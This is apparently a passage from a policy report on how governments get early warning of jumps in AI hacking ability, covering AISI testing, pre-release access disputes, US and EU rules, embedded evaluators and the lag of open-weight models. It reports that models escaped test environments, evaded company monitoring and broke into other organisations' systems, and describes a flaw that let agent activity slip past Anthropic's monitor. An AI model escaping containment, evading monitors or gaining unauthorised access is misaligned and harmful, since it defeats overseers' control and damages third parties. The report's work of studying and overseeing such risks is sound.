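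The dates were also wrong. AISI had declined in May to predict when any particular ability would arrive, so the Zero Energy result contradicted no public forecast. But AISI evidently had private expectations, and Thesis9 reports that it revised its forecasts upwards repeatedly during 2026 and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing. As with the expert surveys, repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts were too cautious. These revisions may also explain the Prime Minister's Office's remark about unexpected speed, made the day before AISI published the Zero Energy results.

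AISI's tests of weaker models did not warn that a jump was coming, but the episode was not entirely a failure of testing. AISI's tests measured the jumps soon after they occurred, and in April they did so before the model was widely available. Without Zero Energy, the government would have had to rely on OpenAI's rating and on narrower tests that Astra had nearly saturated.

AISI could now find out whether such notice was possible by giving GPT-5.6 Sol graded hints on Zero Energy. Zero Energy suits this test because Sol failed it and AISI knows at least some of the routes that Sol's successors took. If Sol succeeds with a small hint, testers could have seen in July that the next model was likely to succeed. If Sol still fails when given most of the route, even careful testing on a finished range would have given little warning. AISI should also run the same test on an older model, such as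 GPT-5.5, to check for false alarms.

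## What access and warning do governments get?

A test gives a government warning only if testers see the model early enough and someone acts on what they find. Before a public release, officials have

notice = days of access before release − days of testing − days of reporting

Suppose a company gives AISI a finished model 20 days before release. If the tests take 14 days and officials need three more to write up and circulate the results, ministers get three days' notice. If the company had shared the model six weeks before release, ministers would get 25 days. Companies could often share models that early, because their own staff use them first. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

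Earlier access could save weeks, compared with the few days that faster tests would save. The company usually decides when access starts, but in 2026 the White House began to influence that decision.

### Britain relies on goodwill

AISI depends on companies agreeing to share their models. In 2024, a House of Commons committee was worried by reports that AISI could not get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly.

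The most serious interruption came in September 2026, when the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. Officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and Kelly reported that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

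The White House then reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. A month later, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

The seventeen-day interruption was longer than AISI's quickest tier of tests, which takes two weeks at most. Britain had no legal means of getting models before their release, so if a company had released a dangerous one during the interruption, AISI might have had to start testing it on the day criminals could first use it.

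### Washington has influence without a testing law

AISI's American counterpart is on its third name. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

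The centre is part of NIST, the US standards agency. Its official web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. When the centre was first renamed, SSTI, a non-profit that covers innovation policy, reported that the centre works through voluntary agreements. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*, an unsigned online reference, lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that cover tests before and after release.

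In June 2026 the president signed an order that offers national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies can choose whether to take part, and the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch.

The administration's informal power seems to be much greater. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that report, adds that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that the government had earlier blocked Anthropic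 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

American officials can therefore probably get early access to most of the important models without a law requiring it. Allied governments have less reason to expect early warning, because American officials may not share what they learn.

Some American states have binding rules, though these mostly require companies to send reports rather than models. Under California's SB 53, large developers send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so California's quarterly summaries are the most likely of these measures to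 give advance notice of a jump.

### Europe asks for forecasts

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to asking companies to forecast surprising capability jumps. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which usually means models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed by August 2025, according to the AI Governance Handbook, while Meta had declined.

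A developer that signs the code divides each serious risk into tiers, such as levels of hacking ability. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. An official could later compare the estimate with what happened and calculate how surprised the company had been.

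Each company defines its own tiers, which weakens the forecasts. If a tier covers everything from a competent student to a professional hacking team, a model could improve enormously without leaving it. The forecasts also go to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders may never learn how accurate they were.

The code also covers when to test again. Developers choose trigger points in advance and run quick tests when a model reaches one. A trigger could be a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development, a date, or a change in how people use the model, such as new tools or a bigger computing budget. This is close to the schedule AISI described in 2024, except that the company does the testing. The code also requires qualified independent evaluators for the thorough evaluations, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

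The AI Act goes further than the code by allowing the European Commission to demand access to a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk. This power was due to apply from August 2026. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Government | What it can see before release | Can it insist? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Models that companies choose to share | No |
| US (federal) | Models shared under agreements or the 30-day window | Not formally, but companies tend to comply |
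| EU | Companies' forecasts, plans and risk reports | Yes, for models covered by the AI Act |
| California | Summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, but it gets reports rather than models |

### Ten members and one set of methods

If two institutes test the same model in different ways, one may report a jump that the other does not. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science exists partly to prevent this. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

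In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice document, the guidance on automated tests mentioned earlier for its advice on dividing tasks into sets. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance also recommends that evaluators define what a test is for before choosing benchmarks, keep settings and scoring rules comparable, and keep logs that let others find mistakes. The network wrote the guidance mainly for third-party evaluators and plans to pay particular attention to AI agents next.

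Members have also published their own advice on questions the document leaves open. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited time first work out who will use a result and which results would change that person's next step. This is good advice for an early warning system, which is useful only if its results can change someone's decision. Canada's institute argues for sharing as much as possible, except details that would help an attacker or end up in a model's training data.

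The network can make a warning more credible, but it can't get its members access to a model. Members also have competing interests. In February 2026, NIST said that the American centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement (NIST, 2026). Seven months later, the White House asked American companies not to share new models with the network's coordinator.

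Governments can cooperate more easily on models that anyone can download. In July, AISI and the American centre jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

### Models that stay inside the company

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, October 2026) says that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Testing before release made sense when a model could do little harm until the public had it. AISI's priority is to develop new technical practices and controls with companies and other governments. These could later become formal standards, but AISI is not trying to make them compulsory.

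Several incidents in 2026 support this view. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had reached the internet during cyber tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, journalists reported a similar case involving a Meta model. Charnock and colleagues say all of these incidents happened during internal testing, so a check at release would have come too late.

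Internal use also makes jumps harder for a government to see. A company might use a powerful model for months to write code and run experiments, then release a weaker version or nothing. Outsiders would see a smooth trend in released models while the company's best internal models became far more capable.

Governments have only begun to oversee how AI developers use their own models internally. Maheshwari and colleagues report that California's law, New York's law and the EU code all require developers to plan for risks from internal use. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the federal government to have regular, confidential information about internal models and the automation of AI research. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on internal use among ten gaps in the UK's rules. AISI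 already has some access to companies' internal systems, since it has tested how well their internal monitors withstand attacks.

### Evaluators who work inside

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees doing similar work. The evaluators would normally work in the company's offices, where they could examine internal systems, read documents and question staff. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

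METR ran the first trial in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The evaluator found that changing one software setting caused the system to misclassify some of the agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be checked. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowing how Anthropic's systems worked. The flaw was in the company's software, so an outside test of the model could not have found it.

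Access was limited in the next trial. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both trials examined safeguards rather than sudden gains in ability, but the same access could give much earlier warning of a jump. An evaluator who could see training environments and unreleased models would learn about a new ability at about the same time as the company's staff. METR's longer investigation at Anthropic in the autumn shows that an insider can learn much more than someone who sees only released models.

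Working on site may also be safer than giving outsiders access to a powerful model, because they might lose control of the login details. The AI Security Institute's August incident shows that outside testing carries risks too. Its staff have since tightened controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run.

For companies, the main drawback is the risk of losing secrets. An evaluator might overhear how one company's engineers solved a problem and later take a job at a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can take such jobs, like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners. Evaluators' findings could also end up in court. A judge ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that accept them run these legal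 risks.

Also, few organisations are qualified to do this work, and those that are might have to take people away from testing models before release. A government could end up with a detailed view of one company and a poorer view of the others.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. This would greatly improve on current practice, but capabilities could still change a lot between reports. If the length of cyber task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow by more than half in three months.

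It is also unclear how quickly a government would hear about a jump. In the proposal, evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior employee, then to the company's board, and to a government body only if other safeguards have failed. One option for reassuring companies is to let them withdraw before the findings are released, which they would be most tempted to do when the findings were alarming. A simple remedy would be to agree on threshold test scores in advance and require evaluators to tell a government institute within a day or two when a model reaches one. This would warn officials early without revealing the company's secrets.

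Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, have promised to accept embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement.

### Four to seven months before anyone can download it

After a company releases a closed model, governments and other defenders may get a little more time to prepare before criminals can run an equally capable open-weight model. Users can strip an open-weight model of its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching, and the developer can't take it back.

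In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. To measure the gap, AISI gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds the closed model with the most similar results, and counts the months between the two releases.

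| Open model | Test | Similar closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

On the short tasks, each model had five attempts with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit to 50 million and using AISI's full set of 96 tasks did not change which models matched. On The Last Ones, AISI compared the average number of steps completed over ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

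The figures of four and seven months come from the best open model's results on two kinds of test, and are not a margin of error. AISI considers the longer delay, measured on cyber ranges, weaker evidence because it has few ranges and because a model may get stuck on one either for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true delay may be slightly shorter.

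The estimate also can't show how long the next delay will be, because the closed models in the comparison all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose jumps open models had not yet matched. At the usual delay of four to seven months, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. If none matches Mythos Preview by the end of December, the delay will have passed eight months. A delay of four to seven months after GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November would end between March and June 2027, which fits the NCSC's expectation that open models will reach similar ability during that year.

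A weaker model may be dangerous sooner than its average score suggests if it is cheap enough to run many times. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

The delay before a comparable open model is released helps defenders only if they can use the best closed models and attackers cannot. A British bank that has to wait for American permission to use a new model loses part of its preparation time. Attackers with stolen or illegally resold access to closed models don't have to wait for an open one.

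### Should access be compulsory?

The best argument for a law is what happened in September 2026, when a foreign government made a request and Britain's early warning system lost its promise of access to the most important new models. Companies also have the least reason to share a model when a bad result would do them the most harm, such as just before a major release. The Commons committee therefore wants the government to address the lack of legal powers over access. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will share a model, disclose an incident or act when AISI's assessment is worse than its own.

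Acting on a warning matters at least as much as access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies twelve companies with policies on what to do about dangerous abilities, but the companies wrote those policies themselves and can rewrite them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, so it has an interest in describing the record this way, but no law prevented the companies from changing their policies.

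Companies now voluntarily let AISI test models with their safeguards switched off, and they work with its experts to find weaknesses before criminals do. AISI's director said in March 2025 that companies share models because they want to know about dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). An argument for keeping this access voluntary is that a company is likely to be more candid with a partner that helps it fix problems than with a regulator that could punish it for them. If access became a legal duty, lawyers might decide what to hand over, and engineers might stop mentioning results that worried them.

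A law written today could also require the wrong tests. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* stresses experts' uncertainty about AI's future abilities and how best to evaluate them. Parliament would have struggled to specify a useful cyber test in 2025, because even AISI's own hardest range proved inadequate on its first use in 2026.

British law also has limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the leading developers are in the US and China. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would not cover a model that an American company used only in its own offices. If such a law had existed in September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from the British and American governments, and might have released their models later in Britain.

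A narrow law seems better than either extreme. It could require developers to give AISI access to a model a fixed number of weeks before offering it in Britain, and to report when an internal model crosses an agreed threshold. Deeper cooperation, such as sharing checkpoints or letting evaluators work on site, could remain voluntary. The law would not have overcome American opposition in September, but it would stop a company from quietly withdrawing for commercial reasons. The worry about candour is plausible but largely untested. The EU's experience will help test it, because the same companies now answer to a regulator in Brussels while cooperating voluntarily with AISI in London.
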